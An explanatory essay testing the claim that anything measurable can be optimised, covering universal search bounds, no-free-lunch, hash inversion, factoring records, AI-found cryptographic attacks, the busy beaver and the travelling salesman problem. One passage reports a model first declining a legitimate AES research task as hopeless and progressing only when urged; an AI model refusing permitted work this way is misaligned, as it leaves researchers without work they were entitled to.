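# Can AI Optimise Anything That Can Be Measured? Limits of Computation, Search Cost and Data

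## The claim that anything measurable can be optimised

Verifier's law is the conjecture that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Jason Wei proposed it in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. According to Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, Wei popularised chain-of-thought (having a language model write out its intermediate steps) at Google Brain and co-created the reasoning model o1 at OpenAI before he moved to Meta. In his post, Wei also looked back over the history of deep learning and made a bolder claim, that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". If that holds, enough computation is all that is needed to optimise any task with a score, from laying out a chip to finding a drug.

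Wei starts from what he calls asymmetry of verification, meaning that for many tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than producing one. A finished sudoku is trivial to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but any user can quickly tell whether the site works. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years. People can also make answers easier to check by doing part of the work in advance, such as by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or thorough tests for a programming problem.

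How well a task lends itself to training depends, in Wei's account, on five properties:

1. Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable checking: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: one can rank solutions by how good they are, and not only sort them into right and wrong.

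He bases the claim on how reinforcement learning works. A system makes attempts, receives a reward for each and shifts towards whatever earned more, so anyone who has a checker can build a training environment. When checks are quick, plentiful and accurate, training can take many steps, and each step provides a lot of information.

Wei's evidence is the record of AI benchmarks, most of which are easy to check and most of which AI has solved. This record is limited evidence for the claim. Wei notes that a benchmark without agreed, fast, scalable and low-noise checking would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few of the hard-to-check tasks on which AI might have done badly. Benchmark authors also tend to know the answers beforehand, so a solved benchmark shows that AI can reach answers people already had, not that it can find new ones, which is the more valuable part of the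 claim.

For those, Wei points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. The usual worry about generalisation doesn't apply to work like this, because a system that "overfits" to a single unsolved problem has still solved it. The hexagon problem has all five properties, and Wei predicts that every solvable problem with all five "will be solved in the next few years".

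### The terms, on eleven hexagons

A candidate solution to the hexagon problem is a list of 33 numbers: two coordinates and an angle for each of the 11 pieces. The *search space* is the set of all such lists. The *objective* is the quantity to minimise, here the side length of the outer hexagon. The *evaluator* is the program that checks a list for overlaps and returns that length. The *optimum* is the best score that any arrangement can reach. For many problems nobody knows the optimum, only a best-known result. The *headroom* is the gap between the two.

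Headroom is hard to estimate even for a toy problem like this one. The area of a hexagon grows with the square of its side, so 11 hexagons of side 1 cannot fit into one whose side is below √11, about 3.32. Small regular hexagons never fill a large one without gaps, so the optimum must be above this lower bound, but we can't tell from area alone how far above.

Suppose a manufacturer packs parts this way to keep shipping cheap. The size of the box is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The tightest packing might take an hour to load, or crack the parts, and the evaluator would still give it the best score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* draws the same distinction between a true objective and the proxy objective that a system optimises.

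Packing also includes an *NP-hard* problem: deciding whether a given list of rectangles fits in a given box. A computer can check a proposed packing quickly, but finding one is, in the worst case, at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Researchers disagree about how much this worst-case difficulty matters for the instances that people want solved.

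### Three things "optimized" could mean

Calling the hexagon problem "optimised" could mean that AI has found a better arrangement than any human expert has, that the arrangements keep improving as computation grows, or that AI has found the best possible arrangement.

These readings need different evidence. A new record is enough to show that AI has beaten the experts. Testing whether computation drives the improvement requires running the same search with several amounts of computation and comparing the results. Showing that a result is optimal requires a proof that no arrangement does better, which the evaluator cannot supply because it scores one arrangement at a time. Reaching the optimum also does not guarantee beating the experts, because they may have already found it.

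Wei moves between "optimized" and "solved" without choosing among these. His word "solvable" is also ambiguous. If it means only that a solution exists, then factoring a very large number is solvable, which is an obvious objection to the claim. If it means that a solution can be found in practice, the prediction becomes something like "AI will solve the problems that AI can solve". A version worth testing has to fix a budget and specify how close to the optimum counts as success.

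### Why unlimited time makes the claim nearly trivial

With no limit on computation, the claim is trivially true, because a computer that can recognise a correct answer can find one by testing candidates until the evaluator accepts. Achille and Soatto (2025) build their theory on this observation in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They note that one could prove a theorem by running through all possible proofs, without ever having studied mathematics. Similarly, a plain search over all the moves in chess would eventually find the best one. If a solution exists, the only open question is how long the search will take.

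Trying every arrangement of the hexagons is impractical. Suppose the evaluator returns yes or no for whether the 11 pieces fit into a hexagon of side 4, and each of the 33 numbers can take only 100 values, which is a coarse grid. There are then 10⁶⁶ candidates. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Even if scoring an arrangement took a single operation, checking every candidate would take as much computation as about 2 × 10³⁹ runs of that size.

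Nobody searches like that. In a good packing most pieces touch their neighbours, so a search can rule out nearly the whole list before the evaluator scores anything. A problem's *structure* is the set of regularities like this one that let a search discard or predict candidates without scoring them.

### Levin's bound

A cleverer kind of brute force goes through programs instead of candidate solutions. Leonid Levin published the idea in 1973, in a short paper that also showed that every search problem reduces to a single one. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found the first idea too abstract and cared more about the second. The second became a founding result of the theory of NP-complete problems (the hardest of the problems with quickly checkable solutions).

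Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* explains the mechanism. The search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^−ℓ of the time, so each extra bit halves the share. It stops when a program produces an answer that passes the check. One version works in phases, with phase *i* running every program shorter than *i* bits for 2^(*i*−ℓ) steps. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps to find the answer gets only 512 in phase 19, but gets 1,024 in phase 20 and finishes. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares within a phase add up to no more than the whole, and all 20 phases together take at most about 2.1 million steps.

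Apart from small constants (the example comes out at about twice the bound), this gives

$$T_U(x) \le 2^{\ell(A)} \times T_A(x)$$

Here *x* is the instance to solve, for example a set of shapes and a box. *A* is a program that solves such instances, and the interesting case is the best such program. *T_A(x)* is the time that *A* needs on *x*. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) includes the time to verify the answer in *T_A(x)*. ℓ(*A*) is the length of *A* in bits. *T_U(x)* is the time that the universal search *U* needs on *x* without being given *A*.

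The result is remarkable because the factor 2^ℓ(*A*) depends on the solver and not on the instance, so it is no bigger for a larger puzzle of the same type. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The New AI* warns that the factor may be huge.

Suppose the best solver is a program of 300 bits, which is shorter than 40 characters of ordinary text. The factor is then 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which exceeds the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of the Grok 4 run by more than 60 orders of magnitude. Suppose instead that earlier learning has given the search a better language, in which the same solver takes only 60 bits. The factor drops to about 10¹⁸, and 5 × 10²⁶ operations are enough if the solver finishes within about 400 million steps.

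The comparison is loose, since training a model is not a search through programs and a step of an abstract machine is not a floating-point operation. These differences hardly matter across gaps this large, and neither does the exact size of the largest run. A budget of 5 × 10²⁶ operations covers about 89 bits if the solver needs only one step. GPT-4's training, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, would have covered 84. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal forum post, uses assumptions about chips and running time to estimate about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which would raise the 89 bits to 90. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the training computation of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Even if this growth never slowed, getting from 89 bits to 300 would take around 90 years.

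Hutter found an algorithm that reduces the multiplier to a small constant, but its running time also includes a term that grows exponentially with the length of the proof the method has to find. In the version that Chedid quotes, the running time is about five times that of the fastest program with a provable time bound, plus this exponential term and some others. *The New AI* concedes that added constants, like multiplied ones, can make universal search infeasible in practice.

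Levin is less pessimistic about the constants. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so brains must have some guessing method that is both efficient and fairly universal. Every bit that such a method wastes doubles the time, so it would have to waste very few. He calls this a feeling and leaves open whether every algorithm for a complete search problem (one to which all other search problems reduce) can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of instances, or whether there is one that cannot. Until somebody answers that question, the 300-bit example shows how long an untrained search might take, but it does not prove that every hard task takes that long.

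### What training adds

Getting from 300 bits to 60 is the job of learning. Ray Solomonoff, who developed universal search further in the 1980s, saw that experience with past problems lets a solver write useful programs more briefly, because it can reuse their parts. Achille and Soatto turn this into a theorem:

$$\log(\text{speed-up}) = I(h : D)$$

*D* is the training data and *h* is the sequence of steps that leads to the solution. *I(h : D)* is their algorithmic mutual information, which is how many bits shorter the shortest description of *h* becomes once *D* is known. The logarithm is to base 2.

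The proof divides the search time before training by the search time after it. Before training, the search takes 2^ℓ(*h*) multiplied by the length of the solution path. Training replaces ℓ(*h*) with the shorter ℓ(*h* given *D*), so the ratio is 2 to the power of the bits saved. To bring a solver from 300 bits to 60, the data must share 240 bits with the solution, and the search then runs 2²⁴⁰ times faster. A hint in the prompt works the same way, so ten relevant bits, which is a few words at most, make the search about a thousand times faster.

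Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the theorem follows from simple algebra once they have defined time in the right way. It is still useful because it shows what Wei's five properties leave out. All five concern the evaluator, but the speed-up depends on how much the solution has in common with what the system has already learned, so one task can take far longer than another with an equally good evaluator. Nobody can compute *I(h : D)* exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary string. The theorem therefore explains why some searches are quick but does not identify them in advance.

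The speed-up also has a ceiling. If past and future tasks come independently from the same process, training cannot save more bits than it takes to describe that process. If that description takes 100 bits, no amount of data can bring the 300-bit solver below 200 bits. Achille and Soatto think that real data escapes this limit, and they cite evidence that the information shared by two stretches of text keeps growing with their length *n*, roughly as *n* to the power 0.8. But their formula for a single task still levels off. For a solution 10,000 tokens long, with the unknown constant set to one, it gives a saving of about 785 bits after 100,000 training tokens, 1,505 bits after ten billion, and never more than 1,585. They warn that the formula understates how much data real training needs, partly because later tasks do not come from the process that produced the training data.

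They also show that a system with no penalty for taking longer gains nothing by learning, since it can get the full reward by brute force. They call such a system a savant. So when an AI's score rises with more computation, the improvement may come from greater insight or simply from more searching, and the score alone does not show which.

### When nobody knows the maximum

So far the evaluator could check whether an answer was correct, which is usually not possible in optimisation. Achille and Soatto point out that with a continuous score, it is unclear when a solver has found the maximum or whether further searching is worthwhile. They note that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether a score can still be improved. If someone has proved what the maximum is and that a solution reaches it, the problem becomes a yes-or-no question again.

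A solver that can forecast the result of another attempt can decide sensibly when to stop. Each possible attempt has a reservation value, which is the current best score at which the attempt's expected gain equals the value of the resources it uses. Suppose an attempt uses resources worth 1 point and has a 10% chance of scoring 100, and otherwise scores nothing. If the current best is 90, the expected gain is 10% of 10 points, or 1 point, so the reservation value is 90. A solver that already has 92 should stop, although 100 may well be possible. An economically rational search can therefore stop deliberately below the best possible score, and it needs a good forecast to stop at the right point.

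A continuous score has one great advantage, which is that it can point the way. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, works out how much that is worth when a search learns nothing about a candidate except its score. The quantity that matters is what he calls the coupling width: the largest number of choices that must all change together before the score moves. In one of his constructions a program has *k* unknown two-way choices and the coupling width κ divides *k*. The average number of candidates that even the best such search must score is

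$$1 + \frac{k}{\kappa} \cdot \frac{2^{\kappa} - 1}{2}$$

With 60 choices and a coupling width of 1, where every correction improves the score, that is 31 candidates. With a width of 10 it is 3,070. With a width of 60, where the score stays flat until everything is right, it is about 6 × 10¹⁷. The search space is the same size in all three cases. Wei's fifth property is therefore too weak if it means only that solutions can be ranked. The ranking also has to reflect partial progress, and a valid numerical score may hardly ever do so.

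Silva also proves a kind of conservation law, in which each bit of structure built into the search removes at most one bit of searching, so at best it halves the number of candidates left to score. This worst-case result holds under fairly strict conditions, among them that the score registers only an exact match and that only one program produces that match. The same rate appears in Levin's bound and in Achille and Soatto's theorem, partly because all three measure difficulty by program length.

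A method that uses more than the score can do far better. In another of Silva's examples, a program's output contains a hidden binary number. A search by score needs about 2^*k* / 2 attempts on average to find its *k* digits, while a method that reads the output directly recovers them with a few arithmetic operations per digit. But if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), then every method that runs in polynomial time fails on almost all of some family of targets, even though a short, fast program generates each target. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them.

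## Code-breaking problems and the busy beaver

Cryptographers try to build problems whose answers anyone can check quickly but nobody can find. If the claim is true, such problems cannot exist. Cryptographers' hash functions and encryption schemes are candidates for one-way functions. The busy beaver problem, from the theory of computation, is a stronger challenge to the claim because a theorem rules out a general solution.

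### Hash inversion

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, which Bitcoin uses, returns 256 bits. Inverting it means finding an input that produces a given hash. Running a candidate through the function and comparing the result with the given hash takes well under a millisecond.

SHA-256 mixes its input so thoroughly that flipping one input bit changes about half of the output bits, in no pattern that anyone can predict. The output of a wrong guess still matches the target in about 128 of its 256 bits by chance. Scoring guesses by the number of matching bits would nominally satisfy all five of Wei's properties, including continuous reward, but the score would be useless for searching. An input whose output matches 200 bits is no nearer to the answer than one whose output matches 120, because any small change to the input scrambles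 the output again.

A search by trial therefore needs about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts on average. The Bitcoin network computes very roughly 10²¹ hashes a second, which is 3 × 10²⁸ a year. At that rate the search would take about 4 × 10⁴⁸ years.

Bitcoin mining also tests whether near misses help, with a lot of money at stake. Miners compete to find an input whose hash starts with enough zero bits, and one of them succeeds about every ten minutes. At 10²¹ hashes a second, they make 6 × 10²³ attempts in that time, enough to find a hash with about 79 leading zeros. A miner who could get from a hash with 70 zeros to one with 79 without starting afresh would beat everyone else. Apart from small savings in how they compute each hash, miners compete by buying faster chips and cheaper electricity.

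All this assumes that the input is unpredictable. In November 2026 somebody with early access to an Anthropic paper posted a hash of its title, to prove later that they had seen it. Reports differ on who it was. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, names the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson, while Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reproduces a post by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi. Less than an hour after Kobeissi's post, Michael Debono published the full title, which he had found using two language models, Gemini and Fable. Aaronson describes the method as guessing every plausible title.

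The hash function worked as intended. Even at a billion guesses a second, an hour covers only about 2⁴² titles, so the title probably held no more than about 42 bits of surprise for someone who knew the field and had followed the rumours. Achille and Soatto's theorem describes how such knowledge shortens a search, though no such knowledge can shorten the search for a random 256-bit password.

### Factoring and Keles's objection

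Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, and multiplying them together checks the answer. The encryption system RSA depends on large numbers being hard to factor. Keles (2025), in *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet*, uses factoring as a counterexample to the view that models will eventually solve every problem whose answer can be checked. If that view were right, one could train a model until it factored any number.

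Keles thinks this would fail because the checker gives no information about how wrong an answer is. A system can compare two chess games or two programs and learn from what made one better, but it learns nothing from two wrong factorisations. He therefore proposes "verifiable progress", rather than verifiability, as the limit. He also considers the reply that a model could learn to divide and then try one divisor after another. He argues that this would only copy what a processor already does, whereas a model that improves at chess learns patterns at a higher level than the individual operations.

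The University of Maryland's *Factoring Is Probably Not NPC* quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in the 1870s that probably nobody but himself would ever know which two numbers multiply to 8,616,460,799. The guess 92,825 × 92,825 misses by only 19,826, or about two parts in a million, but the true factors, 89,681 and 96,079, are each more than 3,000 away from 92,825. A checker can easily measure how far off the product is, but that measurement doesn't show which way to change the guess.

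Keles is mistaken, though, when he adds that scientists have found nothing essentially better than brute-force trials. On Jevons's number, dividing by every prime in turn takes about 8,700 divisions. Pierre de Fermat's method from the 17th century takes 56 steps. Start at 92,825, the first whole number whose square exceeds the target, and go up until the square minus the target is itself a square. This happens at 92,880:

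$$92{,}880^2 - 8{,}616{,}460{,}799 = 3{,}199^2$$

The target is then a difference of two squares, which factors into (92,880 − 3,199) × (92,880 + 3,199).

Fermat's method is only this quick when the factors are close together. The number field sieve, the best known method for large numbers on ordinary computers, looks for two squares whose difference is a *multiple* of the target *N*, which is enough to give a factor most of the time. To find them, it collects billions of relations, which are equations between numbers that split entirely into small primes. It then combines relations until every prime appears an even number of times, which makes both sides squares. The expected running time is about

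$$\exp\left((1.923 + o(1))\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

where *o*(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Trial division takes up to √*N* steps, or exp(½ ln *N*). Since ln *N* is proportional to the number of digits, the exponent for trial division grows in step with the digits, and the exponent for the sieve grows only a little faster than their cube root.

*Factorization of RSA-250* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reports factoring a 250-digit (829-bit) challenge number in about 2,700 core-years, or 2 × 10²⁰ clock cycles. Trial division would have needed about 10¹²² divisions.

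The sieve also provides a measure of progress, which the checker does not. Its operators know roughly how many relations they need and can track how many they have found. That measure came from number theory, and running the checker more times would not have produced it. Keles allows for such discoveries by making his conclusion conditional on models not finding patterns that people have missed. His objection is best read as a claim about what can be learned from a checker, and it leaves open how hard the problem is.

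So far AI has helped set factoring records by making the known method more efficient. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* describes how Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 in September 2026. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, a member of the RSA-250 team says this should take about three times as much computation as their own record. Lu moved the sieve to graphics processors, and Cognition's Devin coding agents helped him write and tune the code. The run took 4,900 GPU-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Lu estimates a tenfold saving on the sieving step over the best public work, and says he used no new mathematics. Freedom Bunker also credits an Anthropic engineer with factoring the larger RSA-896 that month, with help from Claude and up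 to 2,048 graphics chips, but its report is a reposted news item, which is weak evidence for a record.

None of this comes close to breaking the 2,048-bit keys in everyday use. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that factoring one would take about 10¹⁰ times the effort of RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost $4 quadrillion, or more than thirty years of the world's economic output. Another tenfold saving would still leave a cost of $400 trillion.

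In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time. It uses the fact that when successive powers of a number are divided by *N*, the number to be factored, the remainders repeat. The powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 8 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the sequence starts again, so its period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2² = 4, and the neighbours of this 4, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a large *N* the period is far too long to find by listing remainders, but a quantum computer can find it efficiently.

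Nobody has a quantum computer that could break a real key, but the estimated requirements are falling. Webster (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 100,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). The French company Alice & Bob has since estimated that it would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. That estimate assumes qubits that avoid one type of error for 100 years, but the company has so far achieved only 44 minutes.

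Factoring is only conjectured to be hard, even on ordinary computers. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a polynomial-time method. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that the best-known rumour came from a blog comment by Aaronson, who later struck it out and asked people not to cite it. Germany's cybersecurity agency still opened a review, according to Reuters' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). No laboratory has claimed such a result, and experts were sceptical, but they had no theorem that ruled it out.

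### What AI has done against ciphers

Attackers rarely begin with a full block cipher, which scrambles data in repeated rounds. After a few rounds, some statistical trace of the input survives. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to detect this trace in Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds. He encrypted pairs of messages that differed in a fixed way, and the network learned to tell the encrypted pairs from random data. It still worked after seven rounds, and Gohr used it to recover the last-round key of an 11-round version, as *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) summarises.

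The attack avoids the all-or-nothing check by scoring part of the key separately. The attacker guesses the key of the final round, undoes that round and looks for the trace. If the trace is there, the guess is probably right. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) applies similar networks to two other small ciphers and explains that more accurate networks allow attacks on more rounds or with higher success rates. However, each extra round weakens the trace, and designers add rounds until there is no trace left to learn from.

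In 2026 language models began to find attacks by working on the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other applies to AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, reduced from 10 rounds to 7. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that finding each attack cost about $100,000 in computation. Within 60 hours the model found a symmetry in HAWK that experts had missed in more than two years of study. The AES attack improves on earlier ones by a factor of 200 to 800. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) cautions that the two results are very different in quality, and neither affects a system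 in use.

The model at first declined the AES task on the grounds that further improvement was impossible. It made progress only after a researcher urged it to look for new ideas. Its forecast of no further improvement was wrong by a factor of at least 200.

Companies choose which successes to announce, so a fixed list of targets is better evidence. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) sets 191 tasks, mostly on schemes entered in public standardisation contests. Five leading models solved a large majority of the tasks with known practical breaks. They did far worse on schemes without one, but found some new attacks, including a full key recovery against the cipher SpoC that two models reached independently. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later claimed that an unreleased model had found more new attacks, including one that produces collisions in Waterfall-256, an old candidate for a hash standard,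 in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. A collision is any two different inputs with the same hash. Finding one is easier than inversion, but still takes about 2¹²⁸ trials for an ideal 256-bit hash, so a 0.045-second attack would mean that Waterfall had a great deal of structure that its designers missed.

An attacker can also break RSA without factoring the key. Researchers in San Diego and Nancy found an attack on "textbook" RSA, which leaves out the usual padding of messages. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack cuts the work for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰, but the attacker must first query a device that holds the key billions of times. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents, working with researchers from San Diego and the French institute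 Inria, then beat the best known attack on a type of 1,024-bit RSA signature by a factor of 1,600. The new attack needs less than a thousandth of the computation required to factor the key.

The most far-reaching AI result so far concerns lattices, grids of points in many dimensions that underlie the encryption meant to replace RSA. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, for some of the lattice problems behind two new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For lattices of a fixed rank, its running time grows quasi-polynomially, as *n*^*O*(log *n*), where *n* measures the size of the algebraic structure. Ignoring constants, *n* = 1,024 would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for a method that takes 2^*n* steps.

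The constants make the method useless for now, though the 21 researchers who reviewed it expect improvements. They put the amount of computation needed to break today's encryption this way at a number with at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). That is far more than the 10⁷⁷ trials needed to invert SHA-256. At real key sizes the method is much slower than existing attacks, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* notes. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. Aaronson first wrote that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*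 (2026), he added that the computation needed also grows exponentially with the rank, and that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this.

A cipher is considered hard to break partly because past attempts have failed, and AI is now making new attempts quickly. Some of these have found structure where experts had seen none. SHA-256, full AES and RSA-2048 remain unbroken so far.

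### The busy beaver

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, with a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and whether the machine halts or enters another state. The busy beaver value *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps any machine with *n* states can take before halting when started on a tape of zeros. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no program can compute.

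The proof is by contradiction. If some program could compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, one could build a Turing machine that writes a large number *m* on its tape, computes *S*(*m*), counts up to that value one step at a time and halts. Writing *m* takes roughly log₂ *m* states and the rest takes a fixed number *c*, so for a large enough *m* the machine has fewer than *m* states. But it runs for more than *S*(*m*) steps, which no halting machine with *m* states or fewer can do. So the program cannot exist. The proof does not depend on speed or memory, so a faster computer or a cleverer AI would not help.

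Anyone can count a machine's steps, but the count becomes a score only when the machine halts. A machine still running after a trillion steps may halt on the next one or never. Running the machines therefore gives only lower bounds on *S*(*n*), and showing that a value is the maximum requires proving that every machine still running will run forever. Wei can fairly reply that this task fails his condition of fast checking. But it does refute the broader slogan, even with unlimited computation, if "optimized" means reaching the optimum for every size and knowing that it is the optimum.

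Some individual values can still be proved. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) prove that *S*(5) is 47,176,870. Their online collaboration completed the proof in 2024, establishing the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years. There are about 17 trillion possible rule tables with five states. The proof leaves out duplicates and irrelevant variations, which reduces the total to 181,385,789 machines, and determines whether each one halts. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the whole argument. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989, so for 35 years nobody knew that the best-known result could not be improved.

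The theorem rules out a single program that computes *S*(*n*) for every *n*. It does not make any particular value unknowable, since each *S*(*n*) is a definite number that some program prints. However, no one set of true axioms can settle every value. If one could, a program could compute *S*(*n*) by listing all the proofs from those axioms until it reached the one that settled the value. The standard axioms of mathematics first fail to settle a value at 745 or fewer states.

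Finding *S*(6) may already be impossible in practice. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, to give 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This looks extremely unlikely, but nobody knows how to prove it never happens. In June 2025 a contributor called mxdys raised the lower bound on *S*(6) to 2↑↑↑5. This is a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody could run a machine for that many steps, so contributors analyse its behaviour to prove how long it runs.

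### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Take a finite search space and a finite set of possible scores, and let *f* be any function that gives each candidate a score. A search method *a* picks candidates one at a time, never repeats one and sees only the scores so far. Write *d_m* for the list of scores from its first *m* candidates. Then for any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

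$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible *f*. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both, even if one method is a sophisticated optimiser and the other picks at random.

An example with three candidates, A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible scoring functions, and measuring A's score leaves four. B and C each score 1 in two of those four, so A's score doesn't help in choosing which to try next.

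The usual reply, which a count of the functions supports, is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions. With 20 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million candidates and 2^1,048,576 ways to label each of them good or bad. Programs shorter than 1,000 bits can compute fewer than 2^1,000 of these labellings, a fraction below 2^−1,047,576. Almost every function in Wolpert and Macready's average is a random table with no shorter description, while people usually score real tasks with short programs or physical processes with many regularities. The theorem also covers only methods that learn from scores alone, so it does not apply to the number field sieve, which works on the number being factored.

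A problem can still be hard when its evaluator is short. The code for SHA-256 fits on a page or two, while almost all possible functions have no code that short. But its designers meant it to behave like a typical function, and as far as anyone knows, a search that uses only its scores does no better than guessing.

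## The travelling salesman problem and the argument from computational complexity

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. It is NP-hard, but unlike a hash function, it has a score that guides a search well. A computer can add up the distances almost instantly, and a small improvement to the route improves the score slightly. Both sides use the problem as an example in a dispute over whether computational complexity limits AI.

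With *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 different round trips, since the starting point and the direction make no difference. Twenty cities give about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, and a computer checking a billion trips a second would take two years to try them all. With twenty-five cities, it would take about ten million years.

The number of tours is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* presents the shortest walking route over 383 mountain peaks. There are about 10⁸²² possible routes, but a desktop computer solved the problem in 0.88 seconds.

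### How solvers avoid checking every tour

One approach, local search, starts with any tour and makes small changes. The simplest change removes two links, *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, and reconnects the pieces with *a*–*c* and *b*–*d*. The length changes by

$$d(a,c) + d(b,d) - d(a,b) - d(c,d)$$

where *d* is the distance between two cities. That takes four distances, however many cities there are. A 20-city tour has only 170 such swaps, so a program can try them all and keep the best. In Silva's terms the coupling width is small, because changing two links is enough to move the score.

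A search that swaps two links at a time gets stuck when only a larger rearrangement would shorten the route. In the early 1970s Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan developed a method that chains swaps together and varies the number of links replaced. Keld Helsgaun's version, LKH, is among the most effective practical solvers for large instances, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025).

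Local search can find the best tour without proving that it is the best. The proof requires a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat. Branch and cut, the method behind the exact solver Concorde, gets this bound by solving an easier problem. In a real tour, each link has a value of 1 if it is used and 0 if it is not, but the easier problem also allows values in between. The method chooses the values that minimise the total length under rules that every tour obeys, such as that the values at each city add up to 2. The solution may contain fractions or separate loops, but no tour can be shorter.

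Suppose there are two groups of three cities, with a distance of 1 between cities in the same group and 10 between cities in different groups. Two separate triangles obey the rule and have a total length of 6. But a round trip must leave each group and come back, so the solver can add a rule (a "cut") that the links between the groups must total at least 2. The minimum length then rises to 24, for two long links and four short ones. A real tour has this length, so no tour can be shorter.

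Large instances need thousands of cuts. When adding cuts stops helping, the solver branches, for example by dividing the tours into those that use a particular link and those that don't. It then computes a bound for each group and can discard any group whose bound is no better than the best tour found so far.

### The records and the cost of the last fraction

The largest instance solved exactly grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 in 2006. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) report in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* that the larger computation took over 136 CPU-years (years of work for a single processor). The lower bound ruled out all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion possible links between cities. The LKH heuristic had already found the optimal tour. In the published proof, the bound before any branching is 963 units, or 0.0007%, below the optimal length of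 142,382,641.

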